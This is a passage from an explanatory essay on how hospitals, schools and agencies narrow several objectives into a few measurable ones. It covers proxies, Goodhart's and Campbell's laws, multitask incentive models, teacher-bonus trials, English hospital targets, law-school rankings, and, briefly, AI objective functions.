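# How institutions and AI decision systems can keep several objectives instead of narrowing to one

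## What does it mean for an institution to have several objectives and to narrow them?

Hospitals, schools, government agencies and firms usually have several objectives at once. A public hospital has to heal the sick, treat people fairly, train doctors and nurses, and stay solvent. Institutions like this often drift towards basing their decisions on only some of the objectives they exist to serve, a process called goal narrowing. The objectives that remain tend to be the ones somebody can count. Economists, sociologists, psychologists and philosophers have studied parts of this process, and computer scientists encountered it when they had to write goals into software.

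Under that definition, an objective must govern what the institution does. A hospital that lists all four ends in its annual report has still narrowed if only two of them ever change what anyone does.

### Objectives, means and proxies

An objective is an end that an institution exists to serve, whether or not anyone measures it. Training, for example, is an objective of the hospital even if no form records it. An institution has plural objectives when it holds several ends at once and none is merely a means to another.

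That last condition needs some care, because most of what hospital managers discuss is means, such as clean wards, full rotas and working scanners. Decision analysts, who study how to structure hard choices, call these "means objectives" and distinguish them from "fundamental objectives". JPT's *Asset Management*, an article in a petroleum engineers' magazine, uses a pipeline as an example. The operator wants fewer accidents because accidents kill people, damage the environment and interrupt revenue. An operator who scored accidents alongside lives, environment and revenue would count the same harm twice. Similarly, a hospital that scores both infections and deaths counts a fatal infection twice. It can stop scoring infections separately without narrowing its goals, as long as the deaths and suffering that infections cause still weigh in its decisions.

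Whether something is an end or a means depends on who is deciding what. Ralph Keeney's book *Value-Focused Thinking* notes that an end in one decision is often a means in another. To a ward sister, the hospital's money is a means to healing. To suppliers waiting for payment, or taxpayers who would have to cover a deficit, a balanced budget matters apart from any patient. Training can also look like a means to healing, but many trainees will go on to treat other hospitals' patients. A rough test is whether the people responsible would still want the thing if it did nothing for the other ends. All four of the hospital's objectives pass this test, though solvency passes least clearly.

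A proxy is a measurable quantity that people use in place of an objective. *Selecting Attributes to Measure the Achievement of Objectives*, a decision-analysis paper, distinguishes natural, constructed and proxy measures. Pounds spent are a natural measure of cost. A five-point scale that a hospital creates to rate how well its senior doctors teach is a constructed measure. The minutes a patient waits in the emergency department are a proxy for the quality of emergency care. Using a proxy is reasonable here because waiting time is easy to measure and quality of care can't be measured directly.

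### Three forms of narrowing

An objective can drop out altogether before anyone has measured anything, because nobody thought of it. In *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives* (2010), Bond, Carlson and Keeney report that people without help often fail to name up to half of the objectives they later call important, even for decisions with serious personal consequences. Organisations can also miss objectives. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008) cite research by Paul Nutt, who found that firms often weigh too few criteria when they compare strategies, and that a wider set led to better decisions.

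When most people complain about targets, they have in mind the form of narrowing in which a proxy replaces the objective. England's emergency departments had a target of dealing with patients within four hours. *Target Culture and How To Defeat It*, from the social research foundation ISRF, recounts what the researchers Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood found when they examined the good results. Hospitals drafted in extra staff and cancelled operations elsewhere for the weeks when the government was measuring. They kept patients queuing in ambulances until managers were sure of meeting the deadline, and they put trolleys in hallways and called them beds. At least in those decisions, meeting the time limit had replaced the care it was supposed to represent. This gaming does not by itself prove that emergency care got worse overall, since some waits may also have genuinely shortened.

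Merging is less visible, because every objective still seems to be present. Health economists often measure the benefit of a treatment in quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs. They give each year of life a value up to 1, where 1 means no ill-health, and add up the years. Herlitz (2025), in *Effectiveness analysis and value incommensurability*, compares two imaginary technologies:

| | Improvement in quality of life | Extension of life | QALYs |
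|---|---|---|---|
| Technology P | 0.2 × 8 years = 1.6 | 10 years | 11.6 |
| Technology Q | 0.5 × 8 years = 4 | 8 years | 12 |

A planner who maximises QALYs picks Q. The totals don't show that patients on P live two years longer, or that patients on Q live much better for their eight years. Whoever built the scale decided how much comfort is worth how much life, and nothing prompts a planner who sees only the totals to reconsider that decision. Sociologists use the term commensuration for turning different qualities into amounts on one common scale.

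Each form can appear in what an institution measures, what it rewards, what its staff believe the goal is, and what its software encodes. For the hospital, the combinations might look like this.

| | Dropped | Replaced by a proxy | Merged into one score |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the hospital measures | It collects no data on training | It counts training sessions and reports the count as training quality | It publishes a single overall rating |
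| What it rewards | Bonuses depend on waits and budgets, and teaching earns nothing | A department earns money for each patient it deals with inside four hours | Managers' pay follows a weighted index of all four ends |
| What staff believe | Senior doctors think of teaching as somebody else's job | Managers think a short wait is what good care means | Staff talk about "performance" as though it were one thing |
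| What software encodes | The bed-allocation program has no variable for training | The program ranks patients by expected length of stay in place of need | The program adds urgency, fairness and cost into one priority number |

An institution can narrow in one place without narrowing in the others. A hospital may measure only waiting times and still employ nurses who care about many other things. Narrowing of belief is the hardest kind to observe and probably the hardest to reverse. *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020) describes "surrogation", in which managers forget that a measure is an imperfect proxy and treat it as the goal itself. Philosophers have a related idea, value capture, in which a person adopts an institution's simplified measure as their own value.

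### Goodhart, Campbell and Kerr

Three observations from the 1970s come up whenever people discuss these problems, and writers often treat them as one. They make different claims.

Goodhart's law comes from monetary policy. In the early 1970s central banks began to set targets for the amount of money in the economy. They cared about inflation, so each country tended to target the measure of money that had tracked incomes most steadily. By 1975 many of these relationships between money and incomes had broken down. Charles Goodhart, a British economist then at the Bank of England, recalls in *Goodhart's law* (2018) that the breakdown seemed most extreme for the very measures the banks had chosen. The oil shock and the inflation of 1973–74 could explain some decline, but not why the targeted measures fared worst. At a conference in Sydney in 1975, Goodhart proposed that "any observed statistical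 regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ...". The Reserve Bank of Australia, which published the conference papers, traces the first reference to the law to his paper on British monetary management.

Goodhart meant the remark as a "humorous, throwaway line" based on a limited set of observations. *Whatever became of the Monetary Aggregates?* (Goodhart, 2007) explains the original point: the demand for money would probably become unstable once governments made it a target. The wording most people now know comes from *‘Improving ratings’*, a 1997 paper by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern about audit in British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." This version turns a tendency in economic statistics into a flat statement about any measure used as a target.

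Donald Campbell, an American social psychologist who worked on evaluating public programmes, reached a similar idea independently. Campbell's law holds that the more a society relies on a quantitative indicator for its decisions, the more pressure people will be under to corrupt it, and the more it will "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". In one of Campbell's cases, an experiment in Texarkana, outside contractors taught struggling pupils and were paid for gains in test scores. The contractors taught the answers to questions on the final test, so the scores stopped showing what the pupils knew and the pupils got worse teaching.

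In *On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B* (1975), the management scholar Steven Kerr complained that organisations routinely reward one kind of behaviour and are then surprised not to get another. For instance, universities hope for good teaching but promote people for research.

The four-hour target shows how these claims differ. Suppose that short waits used to go together with good emergency care. Goodhart's law in its 1975 form predicts that this link will weaken once the government uses waiting times to control hospitals, even if nobody cheats, so officials will lose a useful statistic. Campbell's law also predicts that staff will tamper with the figures and that care will suffer as they do. Kerr's point would apply even if every recorded wait were correct, because a hospital that rewards speed while hoping for kindness has no reason to expect kindness.

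Manheim similarly contrasts the two laws, saying that Campbell saw participants exploiting a metric, while Goodhart saw an inference about a system fail when the rules changed. Goodhart's later account makes this distinction somewhat less clear. According to *Goodhart's law*, the people under control change their behaviour to meet the target, and the authorities, who want to claim success, may ignore manipulation they notice.

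Both laws concern proxies, and Kerr's paper mostly concerns objectives that drop out of the reward system. The laws and the paper cover little about the remaining form of narrowing, merging, which can happen even when the proxies are accurate and every objective earns some reward.

### Values without a common scale

Merging objectives raises a philosophical difficulty because the values behind them may be incommensurable, meaning that no common scale ranks them without losing something that matters. By Herlitz's stricter test, two things are incommensurable in value if nobody can determine that either is better or that they are equally good.

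A health planner might have to choose between saving one life and curing a great many headaches. If neither benefit always outranks the other whatever the numbers, there should be some number of headaches at which neither option is better. If the two options were exactly equal at that number, adding one dollar to the headache side would make it the better option, which is hard to believe. So the options are not equal, even though neither is better. A QALY total cannot represent this, because any two numbers are either equal or one is larger.

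Not all philosophers accept this argument, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, revised by Andersson and Hsieh in 2025, describes several ways to resist it. One option may be better even though people don't know enough to tell which. John Broome and others hold that "better" is a vague word with borderline cases, as "bald" is. Ruth Chang accepts that the options are neither better, worse nor equal, but argues that they can still be compared through a fourth relation, being "on a par". Institutions face much the same practical difficulty on all these views, because their staff must choose without a ranking they can rely on.

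Institutions can make reasoned choices between objectives even when they have no common scale for comparing them. Parker (2025) argues in *Moral craft* that healthcare is full of conflicts that no master value settles, including conflicts between a hospital's own priorities, but that clinicians still work through them. One of Parker's examples is a proposal by Dominic Wilkinson and Julian Savulescu for cases where a medical team disagrees about treating a gravely ill child. They propose that, within the law, treatment may go ahead if at least one informed member of the team endorses it after proper reflection and is willing to take over the child's care. The team can follow this procedure without a common scale for comparing the values in conflict.

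### Where AI enters a decision

An AI-mediated decision is one in which an AI system scores, ranks, recommends, decides or acts. In the hospital, the five kinds could be as follows.

- A score: the system estimates a patient's risk of getting worse, and a doctor reads the number along with everything else in the notes.
- A ranking: the system puts the waiting list in order, and staff work down it.
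- A recommendation: the system proposes discharging a patient on Tuesday, and a clinician accepts or refuses.
- An automatic decision: the system turns down a referral, and the refusal takes effect with no person in between.
- An acting agent: a manager asks the system to free ten beds by Friday, and it works out the steps and carries them out, rebooking operations and arranging transfers.

Kinds of decision software differ in the point at which a person can still add an objective that the software lacks. A doctor who reads a risk score can also consider that a trainee needs to see the case. An agent that rebooks operations overnight may make a hundred small choices before anyone reviews them.

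Software designers also have to be fairly explicit about objectives. *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution* describes how this usually works in AI. Designers write an objective function, which turns complicated inputs into a single number, and the system picks whatever makes that number largest. The number is a proxy for a more abstract goal, so a few lines of code can both replace an objective and merge it with others. When an agent takes instructions in ordinary language, the instruction itself may narrow the objectives. "Free ten beds by Friday" leaves out fairness and training, even if the manager had them in mind.

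### Is narrowing always bad?

Some economists and management scholars dispute this, arguing that an institution with one clear objective is easier to run and to hold to account. *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B* (1994), a direct reply to Kerr's paper, argues that making the organisation alone responsible for complexity and goodness asks the impossible of it and demeans the people who work there. If this is right, a hospital with narrow bonuses may still serve all its ends, because its staff pursue the ones the bonuses leave out.

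Keeping objectives separate also has drawbacks, one of which Herlitz calls value leakage. Suppose one department can buy either treatment X or treatment Y, which are incommensurable, and another can buy either Y or an otherwise identical version of X that costs $10 less. The first department can defend buying X, and the second can defend buying Y. But if each had made the opposite choice, they would have bought the same two treatments for $10 less. Over a thousand such pairs of decisions, they would lose $10,000 and the care that money could have bought. A single score would have prevented this loss, although Herlitz doubts that such a score would describe the benefits accurately.

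A more basic problem, according to Manheim, is that the objectives may conflict so badly that no set of measures can serve them all. In that case, Manheim advises arguing the conflict out and settling on a compromise everyone can accept, even if that means giving ground on key goals, because measures built on incompatible goals are often worse than doing nothing.

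## Why do economists expect rewarded measures to crowd out everything else?

Kerr's complaint about misplaced rewards left open how strongly an organisation should reward what it can measure when it also wants things it can't measure. Most later economic work on that question starts from the model in Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991). Earlier models of pay usually treated a job as a single task, so they dealt only with how hard people work and how much risk they bear. Holmstrom and Milgrom pointed out that many jobs contain several tasks and that pay also affects how people divide their attention among them. If pay depends on a measured task, people may put less effort into the unmeasured ones. Economists call this the multitask problem.

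One of economists' main examples is a teacher whose pay depends on pupils' test scores. The tests cover basic skills but not curiosity, creative thinking or the ability to speak and write well.

### How the model works

The teacher splits effort between teaching basic skills and teaching higher-order thinking. The school values both. Effort is a burden on the teacher, and each extra unit adds more to that burden than the one before.

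The school observes a test score, not effort itself. The score equals the teacher's effort on basic skills plus random noise, such as an unusually hard paper or a flu outbreak in exam week. The school has no measure of the other task. It pays a fixed salary plus an amount a1 for each point of the score.

Noise makes the bonus depend partly on luck, which most people dislike in their income. In the model, a teacher with risk aversion r needs extra pay of ½·r·s²·a1² to accept this risk, where s² is the variance of the noise and a1 is the bonus rate. Doubling the bonus rate therefore quadruples the cost of the risk. The best contract maximizes the value of the work minus the teacher's cost of effort and the cost of the risk. The fixed salary doesn't affect this total because it only moves money from the school to the teacher.

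Now suppose the school raises the bonus slightly. The teacher puts more effort into basic skills, until a further unit would cost more than it earns. If the two tasks draw on the same time and energy, the other task becomes more costly, and the teacher cuts it by C12/C22 units for each unit added to basic skills. The school gains B1 from the added unit and loses B2·C12/C22 from the work it displaces. Balancing this net gain against the cost of risk gives the best bonus rate:

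a1 = (B1 − B2·C12/C22) / (1 + r·s²·(C11 − C12²/C22))

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| a1 | Extra pay for each unit of measured performance on basic skills |
| B1, B2 | Value to the school of one more unit of effort on basic skills (B1) or on higher-order thinking (B2) |
| C11, C22 | How quickly the cost of another unit of effort rises as the teacher does more of the first task (C11) or the second (C22) |
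| C12 | How much effort on one task raises the cost of effort on the other: positive if the tasks compete, zero if they are independent, negative if one makes the other easier |
| r | The teacher's aversion to risk |
| s² | Variance of the noise in the test score |

The top line is the net value of another unit of effort on basic skills. The bottom line gets larger when the teacher is more averse to risk or the test is noisier, and smaller when the teacher responds strongly to pay. Here are some results when B1, C11, C22 and r·s² all equal 1:

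| C12 | B2 | Best bonus rate a1 |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 1 | 0.86 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.29 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 3 | −0.29 |

With independent tasks and no risk, the school would pay a bonus of 1, the full value of the effort. Risk alone lowers the bonus to 0.5, and adding competition between the tasks lowers it to 0.29. When the unmeasured task is worth twice as much as the measured one, the best bonus is zero. Each extra unit of basic skills is worth 1 but displaces half a unit of work worth 2 per unit, so the school gains nothing by encouraging it. A more accurate test wouldn't help, even if AI made one cheap, because noise affects only the denominator of the bonus formula and the numerator is already zero. In the last row, the school would ideally charge the teacher for high scores. But a teacher could easily avoid this by letting scores fall, so in practice the best bonus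 may again be zero.

Holmstrom and Milgrom allow for motives other than money. They suppose that teachers would do some higher-order teaching without a bonus, and a bonus on test scores puts that effort at risk.

### Why a fixed wage can be best

The paper's first proposition goes further, using the example of a builder remodelling a house. The owner can measure whether the builder finishes on time but can't measure courtesy, helpful advice or attention to detail. Suppose the builder will happily work eight hours a day for a fixed fee and doesn't mind how those hours are divided. Suppose also the job is worthless to the owner if the builder ignores the unmeasured qualities.

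For a fixed fee, the builder works eight hours and divides them as the owner asks. If the owner adds even a small bonus for speed, every hour spent on detail loses the builder money, so the builder attends only to speed and the job becomes worthless. The best contract therefore has no bonus, even if the builder is indifferent to risk.

Both assumptions are extreme. Few real tasks are such perfect substitutes that a tiny bonus for one would shift all of someone's attention to it. But the argument may explain why home remodelling contracts rarely include a bonus for finishing on time, while commercial building contracts often do. Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest that commercial work is more standardised, so its buyers can specify and check quality.

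### Other ways to protect unmeasured work

In the model, an employer can get more of a task by restricting whatever competes with it, as well as by paying for it. A hospital that can't measure how well its consultants teach might limit their private practice during working hours instead of offering a teaching bonus. According to Holmstrom and Milgrom, employers should use such restrictions most where performance is hardest to measure. Someone selling on commission can be left fairly free of rules, because the commission already gives them a reason to do the employer's work. An official on a fixed salary lacks that incentive and so faces more rules. On this view, some of the rigid rules in a bureaucracy are a sensible response to poor measurement.

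The employer can also group tasks by how easy they are to measure. In a version of the model with two identical workers and many small tasks, the best arrangement gives one worker all the easy-to-measure tasks and strong bonuses. The other gets all the hard-to-measure tasks, weaker bonuses and a lighter load. The strong bonuses then do little damage, because the worker who receives them has no hard-to-measure work to neglect. This only works if the tasks can be separated. A hospital can't make one person responsible for the speed of an operation and another for its quality. Holmstrom and Milgrom admit that their model "caricatures the problem of how jobs are constructed".

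Economists also found some support for the theory in how firms pay people. Fast-food chains such as McDonald's owned about 30% of their outlets and franchised the rest. Franchisees kept at least 90% of each extra dollar of sales, while managers of company-owned outlets typically had no bonus for sales or profit. This fits the theory because franchisees, unlike salaried managers, bear the loss if they neglect the outlet's long-term value. It shows that firms behave as though they expect crowding out, which is weaker evidence than seeing it happen.

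### Baker's model of distorted measures

In the teacher example, one task has no measure at all. The economist George Baker studied a related problem, in which a measure covers the whole job but responds to the wrong actions. Muralidharan and Sundararaman (2011), in *Teacher Performance Pay*, set out a simple version. Leaving out random noise, it has two equations:

learning = f1·t1 + f2·t2

test score = g1·t1 + g2·t2

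Here t1 is time spent on good teaching and t2 is time spent drilling for the test. The f's are how much an hour of each adds to learning, and the g's are how much that hour adds to the score.

Suppose an hour of good teaching adds 3 points to learning and 1 to the test score, while an hour of drilling adds 1 to learning and 2 to the score. Four hours of good teaching add 12 points to learning and 4 to the score. If a bonus for higher scores persuades the teacher to drill for all four hours instead, the gain in the score doubles to 8 and the gain in learning falls to 4. Before the bonus, a school could have found that scores and learning were perfectly correlated, because teachers who taught more raised both. So a strong correlation in past data doesn't show that a measure is safe to reward.

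Muralidharan and Sundararaman also report a qualification by the economist Derek Neal, that a distorted bonus may still help if people do little work to begin with. For example, suppose a teacher does only one hour of good teaching, which produces 3 units of learning. If a bonus leads the teacher to do four hours of drilling instead, learning rises to 4 units, even though drilling is less useful per hour.

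### Agencies with several masters

Public agencies often answer to several bodies that want different things. A hospital may answer to a health ministry, a finance ministry and a medical school. The economist Avinash Dixit showed that rewards from separate bodies tend to weaken each other.

Suppose three masters each value a different task at 1, the tasks don't compete, and r·s² is again 1. A single master in charge of all three would set a bonus rate of 0.5 for each task. With three separate masters, the health ministry offers 0.75 for short waits, but each of the other two in effect takes back 0.25, leaving managers a net rate of 0.25. They do this because they can profit by insuring managers against bad luck on waiting times. They pay more when waits are long and less when waits are short, and recover the cost through a lower fixed payment. In general, having n masters weakens incentives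 as much as multiplying the agent's risk aversion by n.

Mathias Dewatripont, Ian Jewitt and Jean Tirole reached a similar conclusion for officials who work mainly to build a reputation. Outsiders judge an official's talent from results. If the official has many tasks, or nobody is sure which ones matter, the results reveal less about talent, so extra effort does less for the official's career. They concluded that a clear mission can motivate people better than a vague one. This is an argument for having fewer objectives. So is a simulation by Sendil Ethiraj and Daniel Levinthal, in which organisations did better by pursuing only some of their goals at a time.

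Weak incentives in a public agency may therefore give staff little reason to work harder, but they can also protect work that nobody measures, because staff remain free to do it.

### Two trials with teachers

Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer (2010) tested teacher incentives by randomly choosing 50 of 100 Kenyan primary schools to take part. Over two years, a Dutch charity gave prizes such as suits and tea sets to teachers in schools whose pupils did well, or improved most, in the district exams. Pupils who missed the exam counted as having very low marks, so that teachers wouldn't gain by pushing weak pupils out.

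By the second year, scores on the prize formula were 0.22 standard deviations higher in the participating schools. (A gain of 0.1 moves a median pupil from the 50th to the 54th percentile.) About two-thirds of this came from more pupils sitting the exam, not from better marks. On separate exams that carried no prizes, the difference was close to zero. Teachers held more exam-preparation sessions but were no more likely to be at school. Three-quarters of the teachers interviewed said they had set more homework, but pupils reported no increase. The gain on the prize formula disappeared after the programme ended.

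This was a narrow response, but it wasn't quite crowding out. If drilling had displaced better teaching, broader learning should have fallen, but it did not measurably change. Glewwe and colleagues' estimates were also too imprecise to rule out moderate gains in broader learning, and the gap between the two sets of exams was not statistically significant.

In the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh, Muralidharan and Sundararaman compared 200 government primary schools that offered teachers bonuses with 100 that didn't. Half of the 200 based bonuses on improvement across the whole school, and half on improvement among each teacher's own pupils. Teachers earned 500 rupees for each percentage point of improvement in maths and language, above a 5-point threshold in the first year. Pupils in the bonus schools did better in those subjects, and also in science and social studies, for which there was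 no bonus. They did better on both textbook-style questions and questions that presented familiar ideas in unfamiliar ways.

| | Kenya | India |
|---|---|---|
| Size of reward | Winning prizes worth about 2–4% of annual salary | Bonuses averaging about 3% of annual salary |
| Who earned it | All eligible teachers in winning schools | All teachers in a school, or individual teachers |
| Rewarded tests after two years | +0.14 standard deviations | +0.27 in maths, +0.17 in language |
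| Unrewarded tests after two years | About zero | +0.11 in science, +0.18 in social studies |
| Teacher attendance | No clear change | No clear change |

Muralidharan and Sundararaman suggest two reasons why the bonuses did no visible harm. The first is that Indian teachers had room to work harder, since an earlier survey found a quarter of them absent on any given day and fewer than half teaching. The second is that exams are so central to Indian schooling that preparing for them may not differ much from good teaching. The first reason can't explain the contrast with Kenya, where about 20% of teachers were absent too.

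The design of the rewards may matter more. In Kenya, the prizes went to whole schools, which could raise their score on the formula just by getting more pupils to sit the exam. In India, bonuses for individual teachers produced larger gains than bonuses for whole schools by the second year (0.28 against 0.15). But the two trials also differed in their tests and in their teachers' training, and Glewwe and colleagues could not tell which difference was responsible.

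The gains in science and social studies appear to have come from the gains in maths and especially language. A child who reads better can learn more from a science book. In the earlier formula, this makes B1 larger, because an hour of language teaching also serves other objectives.

### Targets in English hospitals

From 2001, the English health service gave each hospital an annual star rating based on about 50 targets, a few of which counted most. Managers of poorly rated hospitals risked losing their jobs. By the reasoning above, this policy was dangerous because it put strong pressure on a few measures in organisations with many objectives.

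The official figures improved. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) reports that the share of patients spending more than four hours in emergency departments fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% in the spring of 2004. By March 2003 almost nobody in England had waited over a year for a planned admission, compared with 10% of waiting patients in Scotland, 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland. The threat behind the targets probably contributed. *Naming & Shaming* (Besley, Bevan and Burchardi, 2009) notes that England and Wales had similar policies and resources before 2001, and afterwards differed mainly in what happened to hospitals that failed.

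Bevan and Hood doubted that the improvement was all real. Besides the cancelled operations and queues of ambulances already described, they found that:

- In 2004–05 hospitals reported seeing 96% of emergency patients within four hours, but only 77% of patients in a survey said that this had happened to them.
- A third of ambulance services had "corrected" response times so that they fell below the eight-minute target.
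- Nine hospital trusts had improperly adjusted their waiting lists, affecting nearly 6,000 patient records.
- One hospital met its target for new eye appointments by delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. At least 25 patients lost their sight over two years as a result.

Altering the records was the kind of manipulation Campbell warned about. The eye clinic is an example of crowding out in the strict sense, because the hospital met the target by taking appointments from patients the target didn't cover. Nobody had systematically audited the figures, so Bevan and Hood could not say how much of the national improvement was genuine.

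*Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care* (Propper, Sutton and colleagues, 2008) gives better evidence, at least for planned treatment. It compares England with Scotland, which shared England's health policy until 1999 and did not adopt the new regime, and it measures how long treated patients actually waited instead of relying on the published lists. The targets cut the average wait by 13 days and the longest waits by considerably more. Hospitals treated more planned patients without any apparent reduction in emergency care, and the quality of care did not fall. Some managers suspended patients from the list or removed them, but this did not harm patients' health on the measures the study used.

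Club Troppo's *When big brother knows best* (2018) quotes the abstract of a later study of the four-hour emergency target, which found both distortion and benefit. The target shortened affected patients' waits by 19 minutes. Doctors also treated patients more intensively and admitted more of them, at considerable cost. But deaths among affected patients fell by 14%, and the evidence suggested that the shorter waits were the reason.

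So waits for planned treatment did fall, and the four-hour target probably saved lives, even though some hospitals gamed both. The eye clinic's delayed appointments are compatible with the national results, because delays at one clinic would hardly affect the figures for emergency admissions or length of stay across England.

### When crowding out appears

Crowding out is most likely when the rewarded task and the others compete for a resource the institution can't easily expand. The eye clinic had a limited number of appointments, so every extra new patient could displace a returning one. Where people have time or energy to spare, as in the Indian schools, they can do more of the rewarded task without giving up much else.

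Crowding out also depends on how far the measured task serves the other objectives. Shorter emergency waits can save lives and better reading helps with science, but exam technique helps with little beyond exams. Glewwe and colleagues cite a Kentucky programme that raised scores by 0.5 to 0.6 standard deviations on the test that decided teachers' rewards, but by much less on another test. They also cite evidence that school districts in Virginia served higher-calorie lunches on important test days. A bonus will encourage tricks like this whenever they are easier than teaching. Checks such as the outside examiners used in India make some of these tricks harder.

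Researchers can look for crowding out only in work that somebody has recorded, such as science marks or emergency admissions. Holmstrom and Milgrom were most concerned about qualities like curiosity and attention to detail, which may not be recorded at all. The Indian trial and the English hospital studies show that strong rewards need not damage other measured work, but they are much weaker evidence that unmeasured work did not suffer.

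## Why do sociologists and psychologists expect narrowing even without rewards?

Economists' models explain what people do when pay or punishment depends on a measure. Sociologists described goal narrowing decades before those models, often in organisations where nobody earned anything for hitting a target. In their accounts, people come to want something different from their original goal, or give up part of it to keep the rest. Psychologists have since looked for similar changes in experiments.

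### How means become ends

Sociologists call it goal displacement when a means, such as a rule or a target, becomes an end in itself. The sociologist Robert Michels described an early example in *Political Parties* (1911), which dealt mainly with Germany's Social Democrats. The party wanted to transform society, and for that it needed a large organisation with full-time officials. These officials learned to run newspapers, funds and congresses, so ordinary members could not easily replace them. They also depended on the party for their income and standing. A serious confrontation with the state might have destroyed the party, so the officials avoided one. Keeping the organisation alive had started as a means to socialism, but it came to limit how hard the party would fight for socialism.

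Michels thought that every large organisation would end up under the control of a few leaders, and called this the "iron law of oligarchy". *Union Democracy* (1956), by Seymour Martin Lipset, Martin Trow and James Coleman, describes an exception, the American printers' union, which had two internal parties that regularly took office from each other in elections. Its officers lived much as working printers did and could return to the trade, so losing an election changed their lives less. Oligarchy may therefore not develop when officials have little to lose.

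Robert Merton, an American sociologist, was more interested in rules than in leaders. *Bureaucratic Structure and Personality* (1940) sets out the steps roughly as follows:

1. A bureaucracy needs its officials to behave predictably, so it presses them to follow the rules strictly.
2. The officials come to value following the rules for its own sake.
3. They stop asking what a particular rule is for.
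4. A case comes up that the authors of the rule didn't foresee. The officials apply the rule anyway and defeat its purpose.

One of Merton's examples is Bernt Balchen, a Norwegian pilot who flew over the South Pole with the American explorer Richard Byrd. US officials held that Balchen could not yet become a citizen because the voyage had interrupted the required five years of continuous residence, even though he had spent the time away on an American expedition, at an American base.

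Merton's account includes some rewards. Officials had pensions, promotion by seniority and salaries that rose with age, which gave them reasons to play safe. An economist could explain much of their caution from these incentives alone. Merton's distinctive claim is that officials become emotionally attached to the rules. He illustrates this claim but doesn't measure it.

An organisation may also give up an objective in exchange for support. The US government created the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) in 1933 to build dams, supply cheap electricity and develop a poor region. The agency had powerful enemies, including private electricity companies, so it needed local allies. It promised to work through existing local institutions and handed much of its farm programme to the state agricultural colleges. The colleges, which were close to the better-off farmers and their lobby, gained a say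 in the agency's policy.

The sociologist Philip Selznick, who did fieldwork at the agency in the early 1940s, described the results in *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949). The agency's agricultural staff sided against other federal bodies trying to help poor tenant farmers. The agency also retreated from its plan to keep a wide strip of land around its reservoirs in public hands. Selznick called the process cooptation, in which an organisation brings people who could threaten it into its decision-making.

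Selznick studied a single agency, so the book can't show what would have happened without the bargain. The agency's managers could have replied that they gave up some objectives to save the electricity programme. But an organisation can lose objectives this way without any proxy or bonus, simply because it depends on somebody else's support.

### Why officials turn to numbers

Commensuration, or putting different qualities on one scale, is another way goals can narrow. Wendy Espeland and Mitchell Stevens analysed it in *Commensuration as a Social Process* (1998). A common scale lets people compare things they used to treat as different in kind, and those things then seem to differ only in amount. Whatever the scale leaves out becomes harder to raise, and people start to organise their work around what it includes.

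Espeland studied a proposed dam in Arizona that would have flooded most of the Yavapai people's reservation at Fort McDowell. Government planners could put a price on the land and offer compensation. The Yavapai refused to sell because they saw the land as part of who they were, and they felt that pricing it, even generously, misrepresented the loss. The case also shows that a formal method can keep several objectives in view. Some of the planners used a decision procedure that considered the social effects of moving people alongside water and cost, and the government dropped the dam in 1981.

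The historian Theodore Porter argues in *Trust in Numbers* (1995) that officials often adopt such scales because outsiders distrust them. A trusted official can defend a decision by appealing to experience, but one suspected of favouritism needs a calculation that seems to leave no room for personal judgement. When critics attack gaps in the calculation, the official responds with stricter rules and more numbers. Considerations that don't fit the calculation drop out of the decision.

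Porter's main American case is the Army Corps of Engineers, which built dams and flood defences. A 1936 law allowed federal flood-control projects only if their benefits exceeded their costs. Railways, electricity companies and rival agencies challenged the Corps's figures, and the methods became more uniform as the disputes went on. Porter contrasts the Corps with nineteenth-century British insurance actuaries, who had enough standing to tell Parliament that their work required judgement and could not follow a fixed formula. If Porter is right, a government that distrusts its hospitals may narrow their goals by demanding figures from them, even if nobody's pay depends on the results.

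### What rankings did to American law schools

The magazine *U.S. News & World Report* ranks American law schools every year. Its formula has combined reputation surveys with figures such as new students' grades and admission-test scores and the share of graduates in work. To study the rankings' effects, Espeland and the sociologist Michael Sauder conducted more than 200 interviews with deans, other staff and students, and examined online discussions among applicants. *Rating the Rankings* (Espeland and Sauder, 2009) describes reactions ranging from champagne and bonuses to emergency meetings and fear of dismissals. Most educators criticised the method, but they couldn't ignore how a change in rank affected applications and their school's reputation with employers and former students.

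Their book *Engines of Anxiety* (2016) reports that the schools once had fairly different missions. Some concentrated on research, some on corporate law and some on serving poor communities nearby. Under the rankings, schools made changes such as these:

- They moved scholarship money from students in financial need to students with high test scores.
- They put some lower-scoring applicants into part-time courses, whose students the formula did not count at the time.
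- They sent glossy brochures to the academics and lawyers who filled in the reputation surveys.
- They gave their own unemployed graduates temporary jobs, which raised the employment figure.

The rankings also affected people's idea of a good school. Everyone could see every school on one list, so staff compared their own with those just above and below it. On that list, a school devoted to training lawyers for a poor neighbourhood looked like a weak version of an elite school. Some staff began to think of improvement as moving up the list. Sauder and Espeland's *The discipline of rankings* explains this with the philosopher Michel Foucault's idea of discipline, in which people under constant observation learn to judge themselves by a common standard. The paper concludes that rankings changed perceptions of legal education by attracting people as well as coercing them.

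Admissions data support part of this account. Sauder and Lancaster, in *Do Rankings Matter?*, used data from 1996 to 2003 and found that a school's rank affected both where students applied and whom schools admitted. For some schools the ranking became self-fulfilling, because a lower rank brought in students with weaker scores, and those scores held down the next year's rank. Small differences between schools, some due to chance, could grow into real ones.

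It's harder to show that staff changed their values. Schools that fell in the rankings lost applicants and donations, so even a dean who still believed in the old mission had good reason to pursue a higher rank. In November 2022 Yale's law school stopped supplying data to the magazine, and Harvard and several others followed, though the magazine continued to rank them using public information. Their withdrawal suggests that at least some deans had never accepted the ranking as their idea of a good school.

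### Value capture

In *Value Capture*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen (2024) argues that the students are a better example of changed values. Before the rankings, choosing between schools with different missions pushed applicants to work out what they wanted from a legal career. Afterwards, many seemed to assume that they should go to the "best" school and that the rankings showed which one that was. Nguyen accepts that some were only being practical, since employers also look at rank.

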